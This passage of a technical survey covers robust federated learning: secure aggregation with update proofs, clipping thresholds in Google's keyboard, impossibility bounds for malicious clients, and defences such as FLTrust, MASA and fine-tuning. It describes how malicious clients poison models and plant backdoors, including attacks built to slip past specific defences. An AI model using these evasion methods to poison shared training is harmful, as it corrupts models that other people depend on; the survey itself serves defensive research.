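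*EIFFeL* works only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, but it lets the server enforce any test that checks a single update using public values. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested a norm bound, a limit on the distance from a reference update, and two tests of direction. The server calculated the thresholds from 10,000 clean examples, so *EIFFeL* also depended on reference data in these experiments.

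The overhead grows in proportion to update length and roughly with the square of the number of clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compressed the updates heavily to keep it manageable. The table shows the results with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious.

| Task | Parameters | Length after compression | Time per round | Data per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,000 | 2.4 s | 13.3 MB |
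| Fashion-MNIST | 70,000 | 5,000 | 10.7 s | 65.8 MB |
| CIFAR-10 | 273,000 | 10,000 | 20.5 s | 132 MB |

On the first two tasks, accuracy was about the same as when the server applied the same tests to readable updates. On CIFAR-10 it was about 7% lower, which the paper attributes to compression. Without compression, the CIFAR-10 updates would be 27 times as long. If time and data use grew in proportion, each round would last more than nine minutes and use about 3.6 GB of data per client.

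Two independent servers could check updates more efficiently if each held only part of every update and they did not collude. But Lycklama and colleagues report, based on discussions with companies, that organisations have struggled to set this up.

### Newer systems

*Armadillo* also removes invalid updates and continues, but requires fewer exchanges between the server and the clients. This saves time because the server has to wait for slow phones in every exchange. Ma and colleagues report that ACORN-robust, the best earlier system of this kind, needs 9–13 exchanges for 1,000 clients, while *Armadillo* always needs three.

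In *Armadillo*, each client encrypts its update with its own short key. The server leaves out any client whose proof fails and adds up the remaining encrypted updates. A small group of clients then helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. Recovering this sum takes little work because the keys are much shorter than the updates.

*Armadillo* computed a sum up to 8.9 times faster than ACORN-robust, but each client did about 1.6 times as much computation. Ma and colleagues chose their settings for at most 5% malicious clients, and their privacy proof assumes that the server follows the protocol.

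*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) attaches the proofs directly to the encrypted updates. Its method covers both a norm bound and a limit on each parameter, without a separate range proof for every parameter.

These systems reduce the resources needed for proofs, but they don't make the underlying test better at detecting malicious updates. Reversed updates and backdoors on rare inputs can still satisfy a norm bound.

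### Learning a threshold from one bit per client

The quantile rule of Andrew and colleagues works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the number of clients whose norm is within the current threshold. Each client can include one extra entry in its masked update, a 1 if its norm is within the threshold or a 0 if it is above. The server then sees the total of these entries but no individual client's answer.

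Andrew and colleagues also add random noise to the total so that it reveals little about any one client. With the amount of noise they recommend, the estimated share of clients within the threshold is off by less than 0.1 about 95% of the time. An error that small changes the next threshold by at most about 2%.

A malicious client can lie about its bit. If a share *a* of the clients always answer "above", the threshold rises until the honest clients' "within" answers alone make up the target share γ of all answers. It therefore settles at the quantile γ/(1 − *a*) of the honest norms. If the malicious clients always answer "within", it settles at the quantile (γ − *a*)/(1 − *a*). The table shows these quantiles for a threshold aimed at the median, γ = 0.5.

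| Malicious share | All answer "above" | All answer "within" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% quantile | 44% quantile |
| 20% | 62.5% quantile | 37.5% quantile |
| 40% | 83% quantile | 17% quantile |
| More than 50% | Rises without limit | Falls towards zero |

A few false bits do little harm. In the ten-norm example, the 20% of clients that are malicious can hold the threshold between 2.1 and 2.2, or between 1.9 and 2.0.

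A client that sends something other than 0 or 1 can move the threshold much further. Suppose one of 100 clients sends −1,000, and about half of the others answer "within". The calculated share is then about −9.5 instead of 0.5, and the rule multiplies the threshold by about 7.4 in a single round. The server could treat any negative share as 0, but the threshold would still grow by about 10% per round and double every seven rounds. Each client should therefore prove that its answer is 0 or 1, which requires a range proof for only one number. It must also prove that its update is within the threshold, because malicious clients could otherwise ignore even an accurate threshold.

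### Fixed and adaptive clipping in Google's keyboard

Google has compared fixed and adaptive clipping in its Android keyboard, Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty language models for the keyboard, two of which Google trained with secure aggregation. The recommended set-up used at least 6,500 devices per round.

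Google used clipping to protect privacy and did not test it against attackers, so the results show how it affects ordinary training but not how well it stops malicious updates.

A fixed clipping norm produced models comparable to or slightly better than those from the adaptive quantile rule, and was more reliable when many devices took part in each round. With adaptive clipping, the German next-word model made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. A fixed norm also suited the privacy method, which adds noise on the assumption that the norm stays constant. The server could therefore change the norm only when it restarted the noise procedure, about every 1,000 rounds.

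The quantile rule was still useful for choosing the fixed norm. When Google trained the British English model with adaptive clipping, the estimated median norm stabilised, and Xu and colleagues used it to fix the norm at 5. They found that the exact value mattered little for a given model, but that suitable values varied widely between models. A defender could likewise learn a norm in a trial run and then fix it, but the fixed value would become looser as honest updates shrank.

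The version with secure aggregation also clips updates to a fixed norm. Each phone clips its own update, and the published algorithm doesn't require proof of this, so a phone running altered software could skip the clipping.

Adding proofs at this scale would take a lot of computation and data transfer. Lycklama and colleagues timed the norm proof on an update with 262,000 parameters. The smallest keyboard models have about 2.4 million, nine times as many. If proving time, checking time and proof size grew in proportion, each client would need about 24 minutes on a fast machine to prove its norm, and would upload nearly 700 MB per round. Checking 6,500 clients would then take a single server about 13 days. The server could split this work across many machines, but the phones would still have to produce and upload the proofs.

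## Why can client updates alone not show who is honest?

A norm proof shows that an update is small enough, but not that the client who sent it is honest. Better measurements and thresholds can only partly solve this problem. If enough clients are malicious, or if honest clients' data differs enough, the server can receive exactly the same updates in a situation where it should accept a particular update and in one where it should reject it.

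### Two groups of five

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Clients 1–5 send +1 and clients 6–10 send −1. The operator knows that five clients are honest and that the honest ones hold the same data, but not which five.

1. If clients 1–5 are honest, the correct aggregate is +1.
2. If clients 6–10 are honest, the correct aggregate is −1.
3. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule must return the same result, *x*, in both.
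4. The distances from *x* to +1 and from *x* to −1 add up to at least 2, so the rule is off by at least 1 in one of the cases.

If the groups send +1,000 and −1,000, the error is at least 1,000, so no rule can guarantee any bound on the error. A rule that picks one group at random chooses the malicious group half the time. Watching more rounds doesn't help, because the malicious clients can keep behaving exactly as honest clients with the opposite data would.

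*Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) states the general result that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any level of accuracy once half the clients are malicious. A larger malicious share makes the attack easier. For example, if four of ten clients are honest, four malicious clients can form the opposing group and the other two can send 0.

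With six honest clients and four malicious ones, there is no longer a tie, and the median returns the honest value. The result is this clear only because all the honest clients send the same update.

### An unusual update may be honest

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that when honest clients' data differs, the server can't distinguish an attack it should ignore from rare data it should use.

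Suppose two of ten clients send an update of −4, six send 0 and two send +4, and the operator knows that at most two are malicious. If the clients that sent +4 are malicious, the honest average is (2 × (−4) + 6 × 0)/8 = −1. If the clients that sent −4 are malicious, it is +1. Any estimate of the honest average is off by at least 1 in one of these cases, even though 80% of the clients are honest.

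This example also shows where the limit on robust rules comes from. In either case, the honest updates have a variance of 3 and the squared error is at least 1, so the squared error is at least 1/3 of the variance. This fraction equals *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), the smallest robustness coefficient that any aggregation rule can have.

Karimireddy and colleagues designed an attack called mimic that exploits this problem. Every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The server might notice that the updates are identical, but it can't tell from them which one is the original. The attack gives the copied client's data too much weight. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits when five of 25 clients are malicious.

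| Rule | Honest clients hold similar data | Honest clients hold different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

An attack the server cannot detect is not always very harmful. Under plain averaging and centred clipping, the copied client had only a modest influence. The attack did the most damage to rules that rely on a typical update, because the copies changed which update looked typical.

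### How differences between clients lower the limit

To find out how many malicious clients a server can tolerate, researchers need to measure heterogeneity, which they usually do by comparing clients' gradients. A client's gradient describes how steeply the loss, the model's error on that client's data, changes with each parameter. One training step moves the model against the gradient, so the resulting update is the gradient reversed and scaled.

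Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a condition called (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity. For every possible model *w*, it requires

(1/|*H*|) Σ ‖∇*L*ᵢ(*w*) − ∇*L*(*w*)‖² ≤ *G*² + *B*²‖∇*L*(*w*)‖²

*H* is the set of honest clients, ∇*L*ᵢ(*w*) is the gradient of client *i*, and ∇*L*(*w*) is the average honest gradient. The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. *G* limits how much these gradients differ at the model that is best for the honest clients as a whole, where their average is zero. *B* limits how fast the differences grow as the model moves away from that point.

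Earlier theory mostly assumed *B* = 0, which fails even for simple tasks. Suppose two honest clients fit the line *y* = *wx*, each to a single data point. The first client has the point (1, 0), so its gradient is *w*. The second has (0, 1), where *w* doesn't affect the prediction, so its gradient is 0. The average is *w*/2 and the variance is *w*²/4, which grows without limit with *w*. If *B* = 0, no fixed *G* can bound the variance for every *w*, but *G* = 0 and *B* = 1 match it exactly.

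Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

*f*/*n* < 1/(2 + *B*²)

With *B* = 0 this gives the familiar limit of one half, and with *B* = 2 it is one sixth.

A simplified version of their proof shows why the limit falls. Suppose twelve clients train one parameter, and up to four are malicious. A value of 0 best fits the data of four clients, a value of 100 best fits the data of another four, and every value fits the data of the last four equally well. The honest clients could be the last four and either of the other groups, so the correct value could be 0 or 100, and the server cannot tell which. Any value it chooses is at least 50 away from the correct one in one of the two cases, and an attacker could increase this error by replacing 100 with a much larger number.

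Here a third of the clients can create a tie because four honest clients provide no evidence either way. In general, *f* malicious clients can create a tie if *n* − 2*f* honest clients provide no evidence either way. The dissimilarity condition allows this when *B*² ≥ (*n* − 2*f*)/*f*, or equivalently *f*/*n* ≥ 1/(2 + *B*²).

### The error that remains below the limit

Below the breakdown point, the malicious clients can no longer cause unlimited damage, but some error remains. Allouah and colleagues measure it by the squared norm of the average honest gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the best model. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a value below

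(1/4) · *f* · *G*² / (*n* − (2 + *B*²)*f*)

With *B* = 1, *n* = 20 and *f* = 4, the breakdown point is 1/3 and the malicious share is 1/5. The floor is (1/4) × 4 × *G*²/(20 − 3 × 4) = *G*²/8. The next table shows how the floor rises as the malicious share approaches the breakdown point.

| Malicious clients out of 20 | Floor with *B* = 0 | Floor with *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 *G*² | 0.015 *G*² |
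| 4 | 0.083 *G*² | 0.125 *G*² |
| 5 | 0.125 *G*² | 0.25 *G*² |
| 6 | 0.19 *G*² | 0.75 *G*² |
| 7 | 0.29 *G*² | No bound |

The floor is for the hardest problem that satisfies the condition, so the error on a particular training task may be lower. But longer training does not lower the floor. Averaging each client's updates over several rounds reduces random variation, but not the effect of lasting differences between clients' data. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) studies a newer training method, and its error bound likewise includes a heterogeneity term that disappears only if heterogeneity is zero.

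A server can also get close to the floor. With the best possible aggregation rule, ordinary training would reduce the error to at most four times the floor. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) confirms that existing rules come within a constant factor of the floor when the share of malicious clients is small enough.

An experiment by Allouah and colleagues is consistent with the lower breakdown point. Ten honest clients each held images of a single digit, and one to nine malicious clients reversed their updates. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, well short of half. The theory explains why four different rules could fail at a similar point, but the experiment doesn't prove that every rule would fail there.

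### A short list instead of one answer

With the two groups of five tied, the server can't identify the correct answer, but it can narrow the possibilities to +1 and −1. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) develops this idea, called list-decodable learning, for data in which most points may be malicious. The algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to correct.

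The list can be short because each candidate answer needs support from at least as many clients as are assumed honest. If 4 of 20 clients are honest (α = 0.2), each candidate needs the support of at least four clients, and 20 clients can form at most five separate groups of four. Malicious updates that resemble the honest ones can shift the answer only slightly. Those that differ strongly form separate groups or stand out as outliers.

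Charikar and colleagues prove that if a fraction α of the points is honest, a list of about 1/α candidates is enough to estimate the honest points' average. If the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best candidate's error is at most a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α). This bound is more than three times larger at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5, so the best candidate may be a rough estimate when few points are honest. If at least 51% are honest, a single candidate is enough.

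*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can contain a much more accurate answer. For normally distributed data, the list length needed for a chosen accuracy depends on α but not on the number of parameters.

These theorems don't transfer easily to large models. The guarantee by Charikar and colleagues requires at least *d*/α points, where *d* is the number of parameters. The image classifier of McMahan and colleagues has 1,663,370 parameters, so if each client's update counts as one point, the guarantee would require about 8.3 million clients in a round at α = 0.2.

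Clients usually hold many examples, which can help. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studies data that arrives in batches, each from one source, and gives an efficient algorithm for fitting a linear model. The algorithm returns a list of about 1/α² candidate models, where α is the fraction of honest batches. But it uses the examples themselves, which a federated server cannot see.

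### A small verified sample can choose

Charikar and colleagues also introduced semi-verified learning, in which the learner has a large untrusted dataset and a few examples known to be genuine. These examples serve as reference data. In the case with two groups of five, suppose the server trains on its verified examples and gets an update of +0.7. This is a poor estimate of +1, but it is much closer to +1 than to −1, so the server can choose correctly.

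Choosing from a list requires far less data than learning every parameter. Suppose each verified example favours the correct candidate over a given rival 80% of the time. A majority vote of 11 examples then picks the rival only about 1.2% of the time, and this error shrinks exponentially as the server adds examples. The number of examples needed to choose among *m* candidates therefore grows only with log(*m*). In *A Data Prism* (2017), which studies answers collected from unreliable workers, the number of verified answers needed likewise does not grow with the number of questions.

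*High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) applies semi-verified learning to client updates. After removing some suspicious updates, the method finds the directions in which the rest still vary unusually strongly. It uses clean data to estimate the correct update in those directions, where the client updates leave it in doubt, and uses the clients' average in all others.

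Clean data can replace an honest majority because both give the server a reason to prefer one group of updates over another. A server that relies on a majority assumes that the larger group is honest. With clean data, it can instead estimate roughly what an honest update looks like, however many clients disagree. FLTrust, a defence based on reference data, therefore has a guarantee that holds for any number of malicious clients. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client, and the operator doesn't have to know how many clients are malicious.

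With clean reference data, the server doesn't have to assume that most clients are honest, but it still lacks the information that more honest clients would provide. The reference data also has to represent the honest clients. If both groups of five are honest but hold different data, the correct aggregate is 0. A server with reference data from only one group would reject the other.

The attacker must not know the clean data either. Suppose the honest update is 1.0 and the clean data gives an estimate of 0.9. An attacker who knows this can have half the clients send 0.8. Both values are then only 0.1 from the clean estimate, so the server again cannot tell which half is honest. Zhao and Wan conclude that the server can then do no better than by using the clean data alone.

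### When the updates may be enough

A server may not need reference data if a clear majority of clients are honest and their data is similar. Liu and colleagues call this similarity redundancy. For example, if up to four of 20 clients are malicious, the data of any 12 of 16 honest clients must lead to nearly the same model as the data of all 16. If those two models never differ by more than ε, an algorithm can find a model within 2ε of the correct one. The algorithm in their proof is impractical because it compares nearly nine million combinations of clients in this example and requires each client to reveal its whole loss function. Liu and colleagues also prove guarantees for practical rules such as the trimmed mean, but under stronger conditions.

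Large neural networks may satisfy a similar condition even when clients' data differs. If one model can fit every honest client's data, all honest gradients are zero at that model, so *G* = 0 and the error floor disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach such a model if *B* and the malicious share are small enough. Honest updates become more alike as training proceeds, so attacks stand out more. The breakdown point still remains. In the twelve-client example, a single model also fits all the honest clients perfectly, but the server can't tell which model it is.

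Allouah and colleagues proved that ARC can do better than the lower bound near the breakdown point if honest gradients are small at the start of training. This doesn't contradict the bound, which also covers problems where training starts far from a good model.

Shejwalkar and colleagues expect at most 0.1% of clients to be malicious when the clients are phones. At that fraction, the floor with *B* = 1 is about 0.00025 *G*², which is negligible for attacks on overall accuracy. But the floor measures error averaged over the honest clients' data, so a low floor does not rule out backdoors on rare inputs.

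## How do defences use clean reference data?

A server can use clean reference data to judge the direction of clients' updates, to test how each update changes the model's errors, or to repair the model after aggregation. FLTrust, the best-known of these defences, takes the first approach.

### FLTrust step by step

In each round, the server trains a copy of the current model on its reference data, as a client would, to get its own update *g*₀. It then combines the clients' updates in three steps.

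1. It gives each update *g*ᵢ a trust score *s*ᵢ, equal to its cosine similarity with *g*₀, or 0 if the similarity is negative.
2. It rescales each update to the norm of *g*₀, which shrinks long updates and stretches short ones.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores, and adds the result to the model.

As a formula, the aggregate is

*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ (‖*g*₀‖/‖*g*ᵢ‖) *g*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

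Suppose the server's own update is (2, 0) and three clients send (3, 4), (4, −3) and (−10, 0).

| Client's update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled to norm 2 | Score × rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.72, 0.96) |
| (4, −3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.28, −0.96) |
| (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The last column adds up to (2, 0), and dividing by the total score of 1.4 gives (1.43, 0). A plain average would have given (−1, 0.33), which moves the model backwards.

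FLTrust's size limit adapts in every round, because the server's own update shrinks as the model improves. Malicious clients can't raise this limit by sending large updates, as they can when the limit is based on the median size of clients' updates. The limit on direction is fixed at 90 degrees for every round and task. FLTrust also ignores how many examples a client reports, so an attacker gains nothing by reporting a false count.

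Cao and colleagues changed one part at a time to test what each contributes. The table shows error rates on unevenly distributed handwritten digits. In the two attacks, 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, and in the backdoor attack they multiplied their updates by 100.

| Version | No attack | Attack tuned to FLTrust | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Negative scores kept | 28% | 90% | 94% |
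| No rescaling | 5% | 6% | 94% |
| Only long updates rescaled | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Server's update included with a score of 1 | 7% | 94% | 8% |
| Training on the reference data alone | 21% | – | – |

The worked example suggests why negative scores are so harmful. If the update (−10, 0) kept its score of −1, the total score would fall from 1.4 to 0.4 and the aggregate would be (10, 0), five times as long as the server's own update. Stretching short updates made little difference.

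Including the server's own update in the average made the model fail completely under the attack tuned to FLTrust. Cao and colleagues attribute this version's weakness to the small reference dataset, but that doesn't obviously explain a complete failure. The last row shows that the server's 100 reference images were too few to train a good model, although they were enough to judge the clients' updates.

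### What the theorem guarantees

Cao and colleagues prove that FLTrust's error stays bounded for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that

- the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl and has a single lowest point
- gradients change smoothly with the model and rarely take extreme values
- each client takes one training step per round
- the reference data and every client's data come from the same distribution.

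Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model *w*ₜ after *t* rounds satisfies

‖*w*ₜ − *w*\*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^*t* ‖*w*₀ − *w*\*‖ + 12αΔ/ρ

where *w*\* is the best model, α is the learning rate and ρ describes how fast training converges. The first term vanishes as training continues if ρ is between 0 and 1. The second remains, and it depends on the reference data through

Δ = σ √(2/|*D*₀|) √(*d* log 6 + log(3/δ))

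Here |*D*₀| is the number of reference examples, *d* is the number of parameters and σ measures how much gradients vary between examples. For a given ρ, the remaining error is proportional to 1/√|*D*₀|, so quadrupling the reference data halves it.

The bound is very loose for large models. For the 1.7-million-parameter image classifier of McMahan and colleagues, 100 reference examples give Δ ≈ 244σ. Reducing Δ to σ would take about six million examples. Neural network losses also aren't strongly convex, and federated clients' data rarely follows a single distribution.

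The bound essentially guarantees that malicious clients can't pull the model too far from what the reference data supports. It contains no term for the number of honest clients, so it doesn't show that they improve the model. The evidence for that comes from experiments, such as the fall in error from 21% to 5% on digits.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. They drew 100 reference images at random from the clients' data and removed them from the clients. The table shows the error rates. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

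| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| False labels | 21% | 56% | 27% | 45% | 18% |
| Tuned to Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Tuned to trimmed mean and median | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Tuned to FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

FLTrust had an error of 20% under the attack tuned to it, only four points above plain averaging without an attack. Under the same attack, the trimmed mean had an error of 69% and the median 82%. This comparison alone might not be fair, because the attack was not designed for those two rules, but attacks designed for them did similar damage. FLTrust also stayed accurate on CIFAR-10 when up to 60% of clients were malicious.

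The attacker in the last row knew every honest update and the server's own update. It started with the attack on the trimmed mean, then adjusted each malicious update along 100 random directions, according to how much each direction increased the damage. The search converged at the chosen settings, but 100 directions are few for a network with about 270,000 parameters, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

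This attack aimed only to reduce accuracy. The backdoor attack in the same experiments succeeded 2% of the time on CIFAR-10, but it was not designed to get past FLTrust. It relied on multiplying updates by 100, which FLTrust's rescaling cancels.

### Room within 90 degrees

An attacker who can estimate the server's update can choose the angle between it and a malicious update. A malicious update at nearly 90 degrees is almost entirely harmful but gets almost no weight. Reducing the angle gives the update more weight but makes it less harmful.

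Suppose the server's update has norm 1 and the updates from eight honest clients each have a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it. Two malicious clients send the same update, with a component of 0.6 along the server's direction and 0.8 in a perpendicular, harmful direction. They score 0.6 each, higher than the honest clients, so together they receive 1.2/4.4 ≈ 27% of the weight despite being 20% of the clients. Each round, they push the aggregate by 0.27 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22 in the harmful direction.

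FLTrust keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it can't detect that the same push is repeated every round. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* argues that attackers can exploit defences that judge each round separately, though it doesn't test such an attack on FLTrust. As with a norm bound, how much damage accumulates depends on whether honest clients' data counteracts the push.

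### Independent tests of FLTrust

FLTrust has done well in later comparisons. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, using two datasets, two training procedures, and evenly and unevenly distributed data. The table shows mean results across these settings for plain averaging and four of the defences. "Attack success" covers backdoors and attacks that make the model confuse two chosen categories.

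| Defence | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, digits | Accuracy under untargeted attacks, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% |
| Fixed norm bound | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |

FLTrust had the best average in each column. Its lead was largest on uneven digits, where it averaged about 90% under untargeted attacks and no other defence averaged more than about 70%. FLAME's learned threshold had no clear advantage over a fixed one against untargeted attacks, but FLAME was far better against backdoors, probably because it also compares the directions of updates.

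FLTrust lost its lead on a measure that combined accuracy and attack success for backdoors and similar attacks. FLAME was among the five best defences on that measure under both training procedures, but FLTrust was not. Zhang and colleagues attribute FLTrust's strength to the server's data coming from the same distribution as the clients' data. Mouri and colleagues found that FLTrust could mitigate the state-of-the-art attacks they considered if the reference data was representative.

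In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) examined how FLTrust works. They first trained a classifier of simple sketches centrally, to 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then continued training only its last layer (12,810 parameters) for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 of the original training images as reference data, nearly as many as the average client held. Malicious clients added a backdoor pattern to a fifth of their images.

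| Malicious clients | Their weight, plain average | Their weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, plain average | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

The 90-degree cut-off did not contribute to this result, because every client received a positive score in every round and FLTrust therefore excluded none of them. Most of a malicious client's images were clean, so its update still pointed in roughly the right direction. With half the clients malicious, the average score was 0.43 for honest clients and 0.16 for malicious ones. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that backdoor success fell by more than the malicious clients' weight did, and conclude that rescaling also contributed.

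When half the clients were malicious, the backdoor's success rate was still rising, from 3.0% after 40 rounds to 4.0% after 50, so FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not stop it. When every client was malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection. The theorem allows for any number of malicious clients, but it limits only how far the model can be from the best one, and a model within that limit can still contain a backdoor.

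These figures probably overstate how well FLTrust works, because the attackers did not try to evade it and the reference images came from the same source as the test images. Perifanis and Pavlidis also ran each setting only once.

### Correcting updates instead of discarding them

An honest client with unusual data may send an update more than 90 degrees from the server's, and FLTrust then ignores it completely. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, propose bending such updates towards the server's direction. Their method, BR-DRAG, rescales each update to the norm of *g*₀ and replaces it with

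(1 − λ) × rescaled update + λ × *g*₀

where λ = *c*(1 − cosine similarity). With *c* = 0.5, as in their experiments, λ is 0 for an update in the server's direction and 1 for its exact reverse. In the three-client example, (−10, 0) becomes (2, 0), a copy of the server's own update. The three corrected updates are (1.36, 1.28), (1.64, −1.08) and (2, 0), and their plain average is (1.67, 0.07).

This keeps more information from unusual honest clients, but also from attackers. FLTrust gives a score of 0 to a malicious update at a right angle to the server's, whereas BR-DRAG keeps half of the update's harmful part. Xiao and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results don't show whether a backdoor could exploit what BR-DRAG keeps.

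BR-DRAG reportedly beat FLTrust by 13.4 and 9.8 points on CIFAR-10 at two levels of data unevenness, when 30% of clients were malicious and reversed their updates. But the BR-DRAG paper's formula for FLTrust differs from the original. It applies each client's norm and score to the server's direction, so it discards the clients' directions. Another test used FLTrust's scores in BR-DRAG, but apparently without dividing by the total score. With typical scores of 0.4, the model would move less than half as far each round. Neither comparison shows that BR-DRAG is better than the original FLTrust.

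### Testing updates on held-out data

The server can also apply each update to a copy of the model and measure the loss on its reference data, instead of comparing directions. This single measurement detects both updates in the wrong direction and updates that are too large. Suppose the model has one parameter *w*, currently 0, and its loss on the reference data is (*w* − 3)², which is currently 9. An update of +1 lowers the loss to 4. An update of −1 raises it to 16 because the direction is wrong, and an update of +10 raises it to 49 because the step is too large.

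Zeno (2019) ranks updates by how much they lower this loss, minus a penalty for their size, and averages the highest-ranked ones. The operator has to decide how many to keep. A 2020 method by Fang and colleagues removes the updates that most worsen the combined model on the held-out data. According to Cao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that method, it was ineffective in many cases.

Backdoors are especially hard for such tests to detect because they barely change the model's answers on clean inputs. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* therefore combines the change in accuracy on held-out data with measures of each update's direction and size, and trains a controller to adjust each client's weight over time. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious in each round, the backdoor still succeeded 41% of the time. The system scored 0.53 at telling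 malicious clients from honest ones, where 0.5 is chance.

Testing every update also takes more computation than FLTrust, which needs only one extra training run on the server. With 100 clients and 100 reference examples, the server would have to evaluate 10,000 update-example pairs per round.

### Comparing models as they unlearn

MASA, a 2025 defence, looks for backdoors by making each client's model forget its ordinary task. The server trains the model in reverse on clean data to raise its loss. As Fenaux and colleagues explain, the method relies on the premise that the parameters serving a backdoor are largely inactive on clean data, so a backdoored model reaches a much higher loss during this process.

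In MASA, the server first mixes each client's update with the average of all updates, to reduce differences caused by uneven data. It then runs the unlearning procedure on each model, adds up the losses during it, and rejects models whose total is too far from the median. MASA combines reference data with a threshold that depends on the clients, although the operator fixes the permitted deviation in advance.

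Fenaux and colleagues argue that an attacker that knows the defence could run this test in advance on its own clean data. The attacker would search between an honest update and the malicious one it wants to send, and choose the most harmful point that still passes. They designed this attack but did not run it.

### Repairing the model after aggregation

Clean data can also help after malicious updates have entered the model. A defender can fine-tune the model by training it further on clean examples, to move it away from what the attacker taught it. Fenaux and colleagues adapted a fine-tuning method that starts with an unusually high learning rate. In their federated models, the high rate often made the gradients explode and destroyed the model, so they clipped the gradients during fine-tuning.

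Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client out of 20. The attacker enlarged its updates until the backdoor was too deeply embedded to remove without damaging the model, and the backdoor still worked 87.5% of the time. A threshold or filter limits this enlargement. For example, if a filter stops every backdoor whose updates deviate from the honest average by more than 5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 3, an attacker can succeed only with a deviation between 3 and 5. If a stricter filter stops everything above 2, fine-tuning removes every backdoor that gets past it.

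Fenaux and colleagues tested such combinations on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data. They used the same fully informed attacker and the same 50% criterion for a broken defence as in their tests without clean data. The last two columns show results with the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each combination. For combinations that were never broken, they show results with eight malicious clients, the most tested.

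| Defence before fine-tuning | Broken by, without fine-tuning | Broken by, with fine-tuning | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | Not broken by 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | Not broken by 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | Not broken by 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Fixed norm bound | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

FLAME with fine-tuning withstood eight malicious clients, while the fixed norm bound with fine-tuning failed against four. The same three combinations also withstood the attack on uneven CIFAR-10 data and on handwritten digits. However, some of the defences counted as not broken still gave weak protection. With Multi-Metrics, for example, the backdoor worked on more than a third of inputs. Most older attacks, which weren't designed for these defences, succeeded only 3–4% of the time against the same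 three combinations.

Fine-tuning reduced accuracy in two of the three successful cases. With eight malicious clients, FLAME's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 74.9% and Krum's from 79.9% to 76.0%, while that of Multi-Metrics rose from 78.6% to 79.6%. On uneven data, FLAME with fine-tuning reached only 70.1%.

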